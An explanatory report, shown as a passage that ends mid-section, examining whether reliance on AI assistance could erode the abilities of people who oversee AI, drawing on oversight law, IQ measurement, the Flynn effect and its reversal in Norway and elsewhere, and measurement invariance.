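# Could heavy use of AI assistance lower the cognitive ability of the people who oversee AI?

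## What does it mean to say that AI help could weaken the people who oversee AI?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. Legislators and companies count on it to catch failures that technical safeguards miss, and it depends on people who can reason, notice errors and judge claims rather than simply accept them. Many of these people now use AI to write, plan, search and calculate. Some researchers worry that this help weakens the abilities that checking requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer".

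The worry also applies to whole populations. If most people hand much of their thinking to machines, average mental ability might fall, and fewer people might be capable of overseeing AI. Assessing that claim requires some background in how people supervise machines and how psychologists measure intelligence.

### What overseers do

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its success by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight has to be deliberate because someone must appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

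Their main example is a hospital where an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. Emergency doctors and radiologists use the tool to make urgent decisions. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool works. At a minimum, an overseer may have to take over when the system fails. It is harder to spot a wrong output while the system seems to be working, and hardest to trust the system only when it deserves trust, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

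People also oversee AI outside hospitals, often without calling it oversight. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Agents commonly stop to ask the user's permission, which, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, makes it harder to separate users from overseers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. But the contrast suggests that people use more judgment on a plan than on a single command. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of the permission requests by default, so users are left to review the plans.

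Expert overseers often judge work that they can't check against known answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Such proposals are hard to check because their value may depend on the risks of systems that do not exist yet, or on what a model believes and intends. Estimated agreement between the researchers was 53% before they discussed their differences. For the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose scores were far apart. Even then, estimated agreement was only 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

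Ability is only part of what these people need. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what the system does or causes, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. Someone who reasons well but has no way to change what the system does or causes is therefore still ineffective. Reasoning ability bears most directly on knowledge of the situation. It may also bear on self-control, which Sterz and colleagues take to include staying attentive during a dull task.

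### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk, remote biometric identification among them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version consolidated to July 2026, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

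- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

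For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements mostly concern design. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses the overseer's own ability by requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Neither article specifies how to measure that competence, or how to tell whether it has declined since the organisation last checked. The duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already regulate.

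### How psychologists measure ability

An IQ score compares a person with a reference group. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample of people and uses their results to draw up norms, the tables that turn a raw score (say, the number of correct answers) into an IQ. The sample's average becomes 100. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, becomes 15 points. In simplified form:

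IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

Scores follow a bell-shaped curve, so about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

Suppose the sample averaged 36 correct answers with a standard deviation of 6. Someone with 42 correct answers then has an IQ of 115. If the publisher renews the norms a generation later and the new sample averages 39, the same 42 answers earn an IQ of 107 or 108. Each new set of norms puts the average back at 100, so a population's test performance can rise or fall a good deal without changing its average IQ. To measure the change, researchers have to hold the norms fixed or have the same people take both an old version of the test and a new one.

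Comparing test scores across groups or cohorts works only if people of equal ability get the same expected score whichever one they belong to. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance. A vocabulary question about a word that has dropped out of use would violate it, because younger people would lose the point for a reason unrelated to ability.

IQ tests combine scores on many kinds of task. The justification is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look, as Charles Spearman found in 1904. General ability is what performance on all these tests has in common, though nobody knows what produces it. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that it accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. The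 rest comes from narrower strengths such as memory or speed, from skill at the particular test, and from measurement error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

Psychologists also divide abilities into fluid and crystallized. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Tests of it include Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a series of abstract patterns, and repeating a string of digits backwards. Crystallized ability consists of learned knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Average fluid scores decline from young or middle adulthood, while crystallized scores hold fairly steady into older age. An overseer probably needs both abilities. A radiologist who recognises a faint haemorrhage relies heavily on knowledge gained from years of reading scans. But if an AI agent fails in a way nobody has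 seen before, its user has to reason out what went wrong.

Individual differences in test scores are stable over most of a lifetime. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between people's scores at age 11 and at about 80. These correlations describe how people rank against others of their own age. The ranking would not change if everyone's score dropped by five points, so stable differences between people don't guarantee a stable average.

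### Four kinds of harm that are easy to confuse

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another agent instead of doing it oneself. Someone who writes a shopping list, for example, offloads the job of remembering what to buy. The list makes shopping easier, but a shopper who leaves it at home will do badly, perhaps worse than a neighbour who never writes lists and memorised the items. The shopper's memory may still be as good as it ever was, because the shopper never tried to learn the items. AI assistance widens the range of tasks that people can offload, from storing information to composing an argument, weighing options or finding a mistake in code.

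As the shopping list example shows, a bad result after offloading needs careful interpretation. Suppose a hospital's radiologists start missing more brain haemorrhages after the CT tool arrives, perhaps because they accept its all-clear on scans they would have questioned on their own. In that case, they perform worse while using the AI tool, but the problem may disappear as soon as they stop using it. To check, the hospital could have the same radiologists read comparable scans with and without the tool.

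A junior radiologist, by contrast, may never have learned to find a haemorrhage without the tool if it has highlighted every suspect region since the first day of training. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about users of AI agents, who may never build the foundations of expertise in the tasks they delegate. To detect this failure, researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the tool to trainees who learned without it. They have to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the tool.

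A senior colleague who did learn to read scans may have lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Evidence of deskilling has to show that the same person or group once performed better unaided than they do now. A single test isn't enough to show whether a skill was lost or never learned. The difference matters because a lapsed expert may need only practice, while the junior needs to be taught.

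The claim that general ability has fallen is much bigger than any of these. It would mean that the radiologists had become worse at reasoning, remembering and learning, including in matters unrelated to scans. Only a varied set of mental tests could reveal such a decline, and showing it in a whole population would require giving those tests to successive cohorts.

Any of the four could damage oversight, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An experiment in which people accept bad advice from a chatbot does not measure how well they reason once the chatbot is gone. Similarly, a surgeon or a pilot could lose an important skill without any drop in IQ.

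### The argument in four links

The claim that AI assistance could lower a population's ability, and so weaken its oversight of AI, is a chain of four separate claims.

1. Surroundings can move a population's average ability.
2. AI assistance moves it downward.
3. Feedback between ability and surroundings enlarges the movement.
4. Oversight of AI gets worse as a result.

Historical intelligence test scores bear on whether people's surroundings can change their average ability. Average scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Several countries, including Norway, have since recorded a fall between successive birth cohorts, called the reverse Flynn effect. Neither trend would show that surroundings affect ability if it came from changes in the tests or in who took them.

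The most direct evidence about AI itself comes from experiments that give only some people AI help, then remove it and measure everyone's unaided performance. The history of earlier automation adds observations over years, which short experiments cannot supply. The link between AI help and weaker ability could fail if the losses stay within the task people handed over, fade with a little practice, or affect too few people to shift an average, or if people learn more from some uses of AI than they lose.

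The argument includes feedback because the direct effect of any one change in surroundings may be small. In 2001 the economist William Dickens and Flynn published a model in which people with slightly higher ability seek out, and receive, more demanding surroundings, which raise their ability further. An outside change that starts this process is a trigger, and the multiplier is the factor by which feedback enlarges the trigger's direct effect. With a multiplier of 3, a change that directly lowers IQ by one point would eventually lower it by three. The evidence is partly mathematical and partly based on how well the model fits data on twins and on past changes in scores. The argument could still hold without feedback, but AI assistance would have to do all the damage directly.

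The last link in the argument is between test scores and the work of overseeing AI. Relevant evidence includes studies of how test scores relate to job performance, and trials in which researchers plant known errors in a system's output and count how many the overseers catch. A fall in average ability might do little harm if employers could still find enough capable people for the important posts, or if oversight already fails because overseers lack time, authority or working controls.

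## How have average scores on intelligence tests risen and fallen?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century, and in several countries they have since fallen.

### How Flynn found the rise

Each new set of norms resets the average to 100, so Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, had to look for the rise in people who had taken both an old test and a new one. If a group averages 100 on the new version and 107 on the one it replaced, the sample that set the new norms must have done about seven points better than the sample that set the old ones. Flynn collected such comparisons and reported in 1984 that Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, as Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* recounts. Earlier researchers had also noticed rising scores but mostly blamed faulty sampling or statistical artefacts, according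 to Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015).

Military records let researchers check the trend separately, without comparing test norms, because several European armies tested young men for decades and kept the raw scores. Dutch conscripts gained 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, more than twice the usual rate.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found rises of roughly the same size. In 2014, Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.9 points a decade on the two best-known families of IQ tests, the Stanford–Binet and the Wechsler, and saw no sign that it was slowing. Pietschnig and Voracek used 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people, and found a gain of 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or about 30 points in all. The pace reached 7.2 points a decade between the world wars, dropped to 2.1 during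 the Second World War, recovered, and then slowed again from the 1970s. They suspect that hunger and stress explain the wartime dip, but did not test this.

A 30-point rise is difficult to interpret. The psychologist Ulric Neisser calculated in 1997 that, by the norms of that year, the average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of about 80, and nearly a quarter of the population would have counted as mentally deficient. That is hard to believe of people who ran farms, factories and governments. Either the tests measured something narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense, or people had changed in some way that matters more on a test than in daily life.

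### Which abilities rose

Scores rose more on tests of abstract problem-solving (fluid ability) than on tests of the material that schools teach (crystallized ability). Pietschnig and Voracek found that fluid scores rose by 4.1 points a decade and crystallized scores by 2.1. After 1987, the rise in crystallized scores almost stopped, at 0.4 points a decade, while fluid scores kept rising by about 2 points a decade.

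Flynn's favourite example was the question of what a dog and a rabbit have in common. A modern child answers that both are mammals, while a child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, a sensible answer that earns fewer marks. Flynn first thought the gains reflected only a minor skill at abstract puzzles, because a real rise in intelligence that large should have produced a cultural renaissance and nobody had seen one. He later gave up this view and put more weight on changed habits of thought, arguing that modern schooling and work had accustomed people to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

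The contrast between fluid and crystallized ability depends partly on how scores are compared. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 American children who took three successive versions of the same Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on the non-verbal parts rose most when the researchers compared versions of the test, but scores on the verbal parts rose slightly more when they compared birth cohorts.

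Pietschnig and Voracek concluded that general ability did not rise, because scores rose least on the tests they ranked as closest to general ability. They ranked knowledge tests closest and reasoning tests furthest. However, *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages* (Platt, Keyes and colleagues, 2019) describes the reasoning measured by abstract pattern tests as closely related to general ability. If so, the large gains in fluid scores would be evidence that general ability rose.

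### What may have caused the rise

Pietschnig and Voracek compared the proposed causes with the pattern of gains, and most of them explain only a part of it.

The evidence on screens gives little support to the idea that technology by itself raised scores during the last century. Some researchers credited television, computers and video games, which might train people to analyse images and so help them with puzzles made of shapes. But scores rose fastest in the 1920s and 1930s, before most homes had a television. Children in rural Kenya, where few people had access to modern visual media, gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998. In one comparison, expert video game players did no better on Raven's Progressive Matrices than people who didn't play.

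More guessing could also explain some of the rise in scores. A person who guesses on a multiple-choice test will score higher than an equally able person who leaves blanks, and studies have found that later cohorts guessed more. Substantial gains remained after researchers corrected for guessing.

Cleaner air helped in some places. The removal of lead from petrol and paint may account for a gain of four or five points in the United States since the 1970s, but it can't explain earlier gains. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, gains since 1960 were larger where birth rates were higher, which counts against the idea that scores rose because families got smaller and first-born children score a little higher than later ones. Better nutrition made people taller over the same period and could plausibly have helped their brains. Flynn objected that Dutch men who were in the womb or newborn during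 the famine of 1944 showed no dip in their scores on the army's test at 18.

The only purely genetic explanation proposed for the rise was that people had begun to marry outside their own village or kin, which makes their children less likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Even on the most favourable assumptions, this would have raised scores by about three points in 50 years.

Pietschnig and Voracek favoured the explanation that safer and healthier childhoods let people develop more slowly and invest more in their abilities. This explanation is hard to refute because it covers nutrition, disease and schooling together.

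Danish data show why it is hard to choose between these causes. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) compared the average scores of successive cohorts of Danish men born between 1940 and 1980 with their average height and years of education. The correlations were 0.97 for height and 0.99 for education, but any two measures that rise steadily for 40 years will correlate almost perfectly. Among individual men, the correlations were 0.26 for height and 0.66 for education, and some of the link with education must arise because able people stay at school longer.

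### What a year of schooling does to IQ

Researchers have been able to study schooling more cleanly than the other suspected causes, because governments sometimes change how much of it people get. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Local areas made the change at different times, in an order close to random, so researchers could compare boys who had to stay on with boys of a similar age elsewhere who could leave. The army tested both groups at about 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports an estimated gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling, in a sample of more than 100,000 men.

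In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled the studies of this question. Their meta-analysis covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, and found a gain of roughly one to five points for each additional year of education, according to the summary in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The size depended on the method:

- Some studies used the cut-off date for starting school. Two children born a few weeks apart may differ by a whole year of schooling, and the estimated gain from starting a year earlier was 5.23 points.
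- Studies of an extra year of basic education, as in the Norwegian reform, gave an average of 2.06 points.
- For an extra year of higher education, researchers compared people who had scored alike when they were younger. The estimate was 1.20 points.

The figure for higher education is the least reliable. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* points to a weakness in the method. An early test score measures ability with some error, so two people with the same score are not always equally able, and the one who goes on to university was probably slightly more able already. Part of the apparent benefit of university may be that earlier difference. The problem doesn't affect the studies of school entry or compulsory schooling, because a birthday or a change in the law determined who got the extra year.

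Multiplying these estimates by a few years of schooling is more reasonable than multiplying them by a whole school career, which would give an implausible 60 points for twelve years at five points each. The median Danish man born in 1940 had nine years of education, and the median man born in 1980 had eleven. At 2.06 points a year, the two extra years would explain about four of the nine points that Danish men gained across those cohorts. At Norway's estimate of 3.7 points a year, they would explain about seven.

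The loss of schooling is closer to the worry about AI. In the 1960s, some counties in Virginia closed their public schools to avoid racial integration, while white children could attend private schools. Black children who received no formal education lost about six IQ points for each year missed. They lost teachers, classmates and structure as well as mental practice, so their case is far more extreme than a pupil letting a chatbot write an essay. But it shows that scores can fall when a demanding part of someone's surroundings disappears.

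### The fall in Norway

*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) is the most thorough study of a decline in scores. Norway required young men to take an ability test before military service. The test has three parts: figure puzzles similar to Raven's, a vocabulary test in which people pick out synonyms, and arithmetic. Bratsberg and Rogeberg matched the scores of men born from 1962 to 1991 to official registers that identify each man's parents and brothers.

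Reason gives the averages for men whose parents were both born in Norway. Men born in 1962 averaged 99.5 and men born in 1975 averaged 102.3. The average then fell to 99.4 for men born in 1989, cancelling the earlier gain, and recovered slightly to 99.7 for those born in 1991.

Some researchers already had a genetic explanation for falling scores. If less able parents have more children than others, a population's genetic potential might decline. Better food, health care and schools could raise scores enough to mask this decline for decades, but scores would fall once these improvements had no further effect. Immigration was a similar explanation, since it would also change the average by changing which families have children.

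Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested these ideas by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit genes for lower scores. If scores fell only because the mix of families having children had changed, the average would drop from one birth year to the next, but younger brothers wouldn't fall further behind older ones. If something in young people's surroundings was lowering scores, a boy born in 1983 would have been more exposed to it than his brother born in 1977, and would score lower.

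Later-born children usually score a little below their older siblings, so the researchers looked for changes in that gap. It narrowed in the cohorts born before 1975 and widened afterwards. They estimated that scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across families, then fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 across them. At that rate of decline, the brother born in 1983 would score about two points lower than the one born in 1977, on top of the usual gap.

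The close match took some statistical work. As Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains, a first analysis allowed for birth order and for everything that brothers share. It found a rise, a turn around 1975 and a decline, but the decline was substantially smaller than the one between families. A second analysis used families whose first two children were boys, and made three further allowances:

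- The brothers of a very high scorer tend to score closer to the average, because they are unlikely to have been equally lucky in everything.
- The gap between first and second sons can itself change over time, for example if younger sons become more likely to finish secondary school.
- Towards the end of the period more men had no test score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The raw averages therefore missed some of the decline.

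The two trends coincided only after these allowances, so the claim that *all* of the decline happened within families depends partly on a model of men who never took the test. Both analyses found some decline among brothers, so that finding does not depend on the model. It is enough to rule out changes in which families have children as the whole explanation.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg also checked whether less able men were having more children, and found that they had fewer. The pattern may differ for women and between countries. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023) cites Swedish records in which higher-scoring men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children, but also a systematic review that found the opposite tendency in modern Western societies.

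Comparing brothers does not rule out causes that change over time and affect a younger brother more than an older one. Bratsberg and Rogeberg list schooling, the media, nutrition, health and the indirect effects of immigration as possible causes. The same result would appear if the tests did not measure ability in the same way over time (a failure of measurement invariance), for instance because words in the vocabulary test had become outdated.

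### Did Norwegians lose seven points per generation?

News reports of the study gave much larger numbers than the averages. Big Think's *For most of history, humans got smarter. That's now reversing* described a decline of about seven IQ points per generation and considered what would happen after ten generations. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) put the average for the 1991 cohort five points below that of the 1975 cohort and three points below that of the 1962 cohort.

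The World Economic Forum's figures match the corrected trend, not the averages. A loss of 0.33 points a year for 16 years comes to 5.3 points. The earlier gain of 0.20 points a year for 13 years offsets part of that loss, so men born in 1991 end up 2.7 points below those born in 1962. These are estimates of what the averages would have been if every man had taken the test and only the trend within families had been at work.

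The table shows what each measure of the decline would imply if it continued for 30 years, about the length of a generation.

| Measure of the decline | Points lost | Points lost per year | Loss if continued for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores, men born 1975 to 1989 | 2.9 | 0.21 | 6.2 |
| Average scores, men born 1975 to 1991 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 4.9 |
| Corrected trend between brothers, men born 1975 to 1991 | 5.3 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

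Seven points lies between these projections, so the rate isn't absurd, but nobody observed a seven-point loss. The decline covers 16 birth years, roughly half a generation, and moving the end point by two years changes the projection by more than a point. If the earlier rise had continued long enough, it would have made the average person a genius, and projecting the decline over ten generations makes no more sense than projecting that rise.

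### Denmark, Finland and other countries

Danish records cover a longer period. Hegelund and colleagues studied more than 1.5 million men born between 1940 and 2000, nearly all of whom took the same 78-question test at about 19. On a scale where men born in 1940 averaged 100, those born in 1980 averaged 108.9. The gains shrank each decade, from 3.8 points for men born in the 1940s to 2.5 for the 1950s, 1.3 for the 1960s and 0.3 for the 1970s. Scores then fell by an estimated 0.6 points for men born in the 1980s and 1.3 for those born in the 1990s.

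The peak in 1980 is an estimate. Complete scores survive only for men born up to 1958 or from 1987 onwards, and Hegelund and colleagues filled the gap with a smooth curve. Earlier Danish studies with partial samples put the turning point at about the same time. The recent scores are less smooth than the curve. The average fell by 0.4 points between the cohorts of 1990 and 1991 and by a full point between those of 1991 and 1992, then stayed level. The larger fall coincided with the army's move from a paper booklet to a computer, so much of it may not reflect a change in ability. But the level scores that followed may hide a real decline. The share of men excused from the test on health grounds grew from 13% of those born in 1987 to about 20% of the youngest cohorts. These men were worse off in ways that go with lower scores, so their absence would have raised the average.

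*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026), a review of conscript tests, reports that scores in Finland rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. The researchers who found the Finnish decline suggested that less able people were having more children. Evidence from brothers in Norway weakens that explanation, though it can't settle why scores fell in Finland. In Sweden, between the 1970s and the early 1990s, scores rose strongly on spatial tasks but did not rise on verbal ones.

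Scores on the parts of the Norwegian test also changed separately. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise, which lasted until 1993, came mainly from the figure puzzles. The decline came from vocabulary and arithmetic, and they attribute it to those specific abilities rather than to general ability. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite an earlier suggestion that young Norwegians had come to rely on digital tools for calculation and that some of the test's vocabulary was out of date. If the suggestion about digital tools is right, cognitive offloading has already lowered a test score in Norway. The men would have lost practice at arithmetic, which is a much smaller loss than a decline in reasoning.

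Evidence from outside the Nordic countries is more limited. Hegelund and colleagues cite reviews that report declines in seven European countries and, in a wider collection of studies, in 13 countries on four continents. Some of these declines were found with unusual tests or in very small groups. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* studied applicants and staff in an even more selected population, Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. It found that scores rose between 1992 and 2016 for verbal fluency and remembering digits but fell for verbal analogies. That comparison included only 204 people, so it is weak evidence about Austrians in general.

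Researchers disagree about the trend in American scores. According to Reason, a 2018 review by Flynn and Michael Shayer found that Americans kept gaining about 0.3 points a year from 1989 to 2014. Other researchers have since reported declines among adults in the United States, as in France. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna that covers 1909 to 2025, may explain some of the disagreement. It combines more than 3,000 changes in scores and sorts them by narrow ability. The average change ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. A country's overall trend will therefore depend a good deal on which abilities its test includes.

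### Different trends for stronger and weaker students

An average can also stay the same while people at the top and bottom move apart. Platt and colleagues studied 10,073 Americans aged 13 to 18 who took a test of abstract patterns between 2001 and 2004. They scored each teenager's answers against norms from 1989 and against norms from the teenagers' own generation. If the generation had improved, the old norms would give higher IQs than the new ones.

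Overall there was almost no difference, but teenagers with an IQ of 70 or below lost the equivalent of 4.9 points a decade, and those at 130 or above gained 3.5. The change also varied by age, with 13-year-olds gaining 2.3 points a decade and 18-year-olds losing 1.6. Sex, parents' education and family income made no meaningful difference.

The results at the extremes are somewhat uncertain because the 1989 norms for teenagers came from only 509 people. In a group that size, about a dozen would be expected to score 70 or below and a similar number 130 or above. Small errors in so few scores could shift the old norms by several points, and the very narrow margins of error that Platt and colleagues report don't account for this. The difference between younger and older teenagers is also somewhat uncertain, since each age band in the old sample had fewer than 200 people.

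In Denmark, by contrast, the standard deviation shrank from 15 to 12.2 points between the cohorts of 1940 and 1980 as the average rose, which fits earlier Danish findings that the weakest scorers gained most. It shrank further, to 10, as the average fell. The growing number of excused men probably contributed to this later narrowing by removing low scores.

For oversight, which students' scores fall could matter more than how the average changes. A hospital that recruits its radiologists from the top tenth of school-leavers would notice if the strongest students declined while the rest caught up, but would hardly notice a decline among the weakest, even though the average might be the same in both cases.

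### School tests and adult skills

Data from international school tests are more recent than most of the conscript data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Some 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025.

Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD equates to about a year and a half of learning. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points, or just over a year. Both averages are the lowest that PISA has recorded. Science scores fell only modestly over the decade and did not change between 2022 and 2025. One in five students is now a low performer in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. In countries outside the OECD, reading scores fell by 16 points and mathematics scores by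 eight.

Scores also fell among students from wealthier and better-educated families. The gap in science between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed between 2022 and 2025 because, according to the OECD, advantaged students did worse while disadvantaged students made no gains. Poverty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the recent results.

The OECD originally set PISA's scale so that one standard deviation was 100 points, so a loss of 28 points is about as large, relative to the spread of scores, as a loss of four IQ points. But PISA measures how well students can use what they have learned in three school subjects, and its results depend on the curriculum, the quality of teaching and months of closed classrooms. IQ tests try to sample a wider range of mental tasks, many of which no school teaches. Students who reason as well as their predecessors but have read fewer books would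 do worse on PISA's reading test, and might do just as well on Raven's puzzles. Scores on educational tests and IQ tests can even move in opposite directions. For part of the twentieth century, American scores on a college admission test fell while IQs rose. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that this was mostly because a broader range of students had begun to take the admission test.

The OECD also tests adults. Its Survey of Adult Skills, most recently carried out in 2022 and 2023, gives people aged 16 to 65 everyday texts, numerical tasks and practical problems. In most participating countries, average literacy had fallen or stayed the same since the previous round, about a decade earlier. This isn't an IQ test either. People take it in the language of the country they live in, so immigration can lower the average without anybody's ability changing. An ageing population can have the same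 effect. A person who leaves school and stops reading may also lose literacy but still reason as well as before.

Both surveys are relevant to oversight, because someone who checks an AI system's work has to read carefully and handle numbers. But neither survey can show whether general ability has changed.

### Why AI cannot have caused the earlier decline

Generative AI cannot have caused the declines in Norway, Finland and Denmark, because the scores were recorded before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot that large numbers of people used, in November 2022. Norwegian men born in 1975 took the army's test in about 1993 or 1994. The decline began with the men born after them, who took it over the following 15 years. Finnish scores began to fall after 1997. In Denmark, men born in 1980 reached testing age at the end of the 1990s, and the data stop before 2020. Smartphones can't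 have started the declines either, since Apple first sold the iPhone in 2007.

The OECD notes that PISA scores began to weaken before the COVID-19 pandemic in many countries. An unprecedented drop followed in 2022. Students took the 2022 tests before AI chatbots came into wide use, so chatbots could have contributed only to changes since then. In 2025, students who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who said they did, but weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for a draft.

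The conscript scores are thus good evidence for the first link in the argument, that something in young people's surroundings can lower average test scores by a few points within 15 years in a rich country with good schools. They are not evidence for or against the second link, that AI assistance can have this effect, because the first conscripts whose scores could show it are only now reaching the age of testing. A Norwegian boy who was 12 when ChatGPT appeared, for example, will be 18 in about 2028.

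## How much of the recent fall is real, and how much comes from the measurements?

The declines researchers have reported are small. In nine studies reviewed in 2016, they ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 IQ points a decade, according to Dworak, Revelle and Condon's *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023). A measurement error of two or three points could create or hide a decline of that size.

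### Questions that go out of date

An equation expresses measurement invariance exactly:

E(score | ability, cohort) = E(score | ability)

E stands for the expected score, and the vertical bar means "given". For people of a given ability, then, the cohort makes no difference.

Suppose a vocabulary test has ten words, and a person of average ability born in 1960 has a 60% chance of knowing each of them. By the time people born in 1990 take the test, two of the words, say "haberdasher" and "phonograph", have gone out of use. An equally able person now has only a 20% chance of knowing either. The expected scores are:

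- born in 1960: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 words
- born in 1990: (8 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.2) = 5.2 words

If the standard deviation is two words, the loss of 0.8 words equals six IQ points on vocabulary. If scores on the two other parts of the test stayed the same, overall IQ would fall by two or three points. That is about as much as the average fell between Norwegian men born in 1975 and those born in 1989. Yet in this example the younger people are just as able as the older ones. They may even know as many words, because the test doesn't include words that came into use after it was written.

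Researchers can look for such questions by matching people from the two cohorts who did equally well on the other eight words. If the younger people still do much worse on "haberdasher", the question has become harder for a reason unrelated to ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. This method only finds questions that have changed relative to the rest of the test. If all ten words had become equally obscure, the matched groups would do equally well on every word, and researchers would wrongly attribute the whole fall to ability.

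### The French decline

In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that French IQs had fallen by 3.8 points in about a decade. The figure came from 79 people aged 30 to 63 (Thompson, 2015), who took two versions of the Wechsler test for adults in 2008 and 2009, one with norms from 1999 and one with new norms. Flynn had used the same method to find the earlier rise in IQs, but these people scored lower on the older version, which seemed to mean that the French of 1999 had been more able. Some researchers argued that the cause of the fall was biological.

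Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) re-analysed the same data in *No negative Flynn effect in France* and found that scores had fallen significantly only on the parts of the test that mainly assess cultural knowledge. They found the same pattern in a second study, with steady scores on the other parts. In the five parts that showed a decline, about a quarter of the questions were harder for recent test-takers than for equally able people in the original sample. The more a part depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of a decline in French intelligence.

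The correlation alone would not support that conclusion, because a population that read less and learned less would also lose most on questions about knowledge. Crystallized ability is part of what the Wechsler test is meant to measure. The analysis of individual questions is stronger evidence, because it shows that particular questions had become harder than others of the same kind. A general loss of knowledge would probably have affected those questions more evenly. To find out whether people know less overall, researchers would need a test that gives as much weight to what people learned in 2009 as to what they learned in 1999.

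*Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* used questions that appear in more than one version of the Wechsler test. For people of the same ability, verbal questions had become harder and non-verbal ones easier. These changes made the long-run gain look about three points smaller than it was and produced a false decline between 1999 and 2009.

### The earlier rise has the same weakness

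Whole parts of a test can violate invariance, as well as single questions. Suppose a five-point fall in general ability lowers arithmetic scores by four points and handwriting speed scores by two. If handwriting speed scores fall by four points and arithmetic scores don't change, a change in general ability can't explain the result, so something must have affected handwriting specifically.

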